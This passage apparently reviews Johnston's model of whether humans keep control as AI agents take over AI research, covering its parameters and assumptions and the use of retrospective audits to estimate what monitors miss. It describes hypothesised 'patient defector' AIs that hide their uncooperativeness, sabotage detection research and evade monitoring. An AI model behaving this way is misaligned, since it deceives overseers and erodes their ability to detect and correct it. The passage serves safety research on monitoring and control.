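Johnston concludes from the model that there is no single moment at which developers hand over control. Pistillo and colleagues partly disagree. They expect risk to jump when AI agents begin to set the direction of research and approve decisions such as releasing a model. They note that AI agents led under 1% of AI research work at Anthropic in February 2026 and 26% in August, though senior staff still make the most important decisions. An AI that can approve its own successor is presumably much more likely to pass on its traits. In the model, that would be a sudden increase in self-propagation,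 the quantity that matters most near the tipping point.

Johnston defends constant rates by saying that AI trends have generally been smooth and that his leakage estimate already comes from tests that tempt models to misbehave. His random runs also include some very high leakage rates. But he accepts that leakage probably changes too little in his model, just as he thinks it changes too much in *AI 2027*.

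He also tried letting leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time. For example, a new way for bad behaviour to spread might work for a few months until developers blocked it. Moderate fluctuations reduced the proportion of worlds that ended well from 35% to between 25 and 29%, and large ones reduced it to between 20 and 27%. One unlucky period can do permanent damage, while lucky periods add little safety, so the smooth version of the model is probably too optimistic in this respect.

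The model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is large. It assumes that uncooperative systems never attack or try to capture the cooperative ones, that cooperative systems never run out of capacity to make repairs, and that people never respond to a bad reading by moving money from building AI to making it safe. The first two assumptions make the model too optimistic, and the third makes it too pessimistic. Because of the third, the model can show whether a warning would appear but not whether anyone would act on it.

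### Guessed values

The starting share of 5% is an observed rate of 2.5% divided by a detection rate of 50%. The observed rate averages results from tests of Gemini models in simulated work and from OpenAI's monitoring of deception in ordinary use, neither of which measures behaviour in real AI development. The detection rate is a judgement based on weak evidence. Johnston's range for the starting share is roughly 1 to 67% after allowing for the full uncertainty in both rates.

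He has even less evidence for self-propagation. He set it at 1 partly because cooperative systems could copy any strategy that worked well for uncooperative ones. In the random runs, he drew it evenly from 0.85 to 1.35, so 70% of runs gave uncooperative labour the advantage. The finding that 35% of worlds end well depends heavily on this choice and is not an estimate of the chance that humans will keep control.

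The estimate that AI speeds up research by 20% already looks out of date for at least one company. METR found a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, about 80% of it due to AI. On a simple reading, this means AI labour there is about 0.8 times human labour, which is close to parity. The comparison is loose because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and used a baseline period when AI was already helping. Still, the first of Johnston's two checks may be due now at Anthropic.

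Existing data are ambiguous. The rate of deception detected by OpenAI's monitors fell from about 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. But, as with Agent-3's falling rate of lying, the monitors may be missing more.

Johnston replies that disagreement about values is a reason to sample widely, not to give up on modelling. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simpler account of the same work, compares the model to epidemic curves and bank stress tests, which are also crude but help people decide what to measure. The comparison is fair but limited, because epidemiologists can check their curves against hundreds of past outbreaks, while nobody has observed the process this model describes from start to finish.

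### Systems that wait

The hardest case for the model is an AI that waits for a good opportunity, which Johnston calls a patient defector. Its uncooperative acts could be so rare that the uncooperative share looks negligible until it defects. Johnston's definition covers such a system in principle, since he counts watching for an opportunity as uncooperative in itself, but in practice auditors have to be able to detect the watching.

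He has three replies, all of which assume that uncooperative labour starts as a small minority. If patient defectors try to sabotage the research that would expose them, they can reach only a small part of it, so a detection method they block in one project will probably emerge from another. If they spread by a clever strategy, the far larger cooperative workforce will probably discover it first and warn people. And if training produces more of them by accident, auditors who re-examine old models will keep finding misbehaviour that earlier audits missed.

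Johnston calls these replies plausible but not airtight. The first two are weaker if most AI labour comes from copies of one AI system, because the copies would share any flaw. None of the replies helps if patient defectors are already common. Johnston accepts this, and would use the model only to keep a good situation from getting worse. He would rely on other evidence that the situation was already good.

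The third reply depends on retrospective audits, which are also Johnston's main proposal for measuring what monitoring misses. Suppose an audit this year finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of a model's tasks. In later years, auditors with better tools re-examine the same model on the same tasks and find 4%, then 4.8%, then 5%, after which the figure stops rising. They could infer that the true rate was about 5% and that the first audit caught about half of the misbehaviour. For this to work, companies would have to preserve old models, the tools used to audit them and records of the models' work.

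EleutherAI found an early sign that the method could work. Anthropic's reports on new models also rescore older ones, and the same model tends to score worse under a newer audit. This fits the prediction that better tools uncover more misbehaviour. But the model that judges the transcripts also changed each time, so stricter judging could explain some of the rise in measured misbehaviour. The scores have not levelled off for any of the older models, so they can't yet be used to estimate how much the original audits missed. Even if they level off, the estimate will be for models that companies have already replaced.
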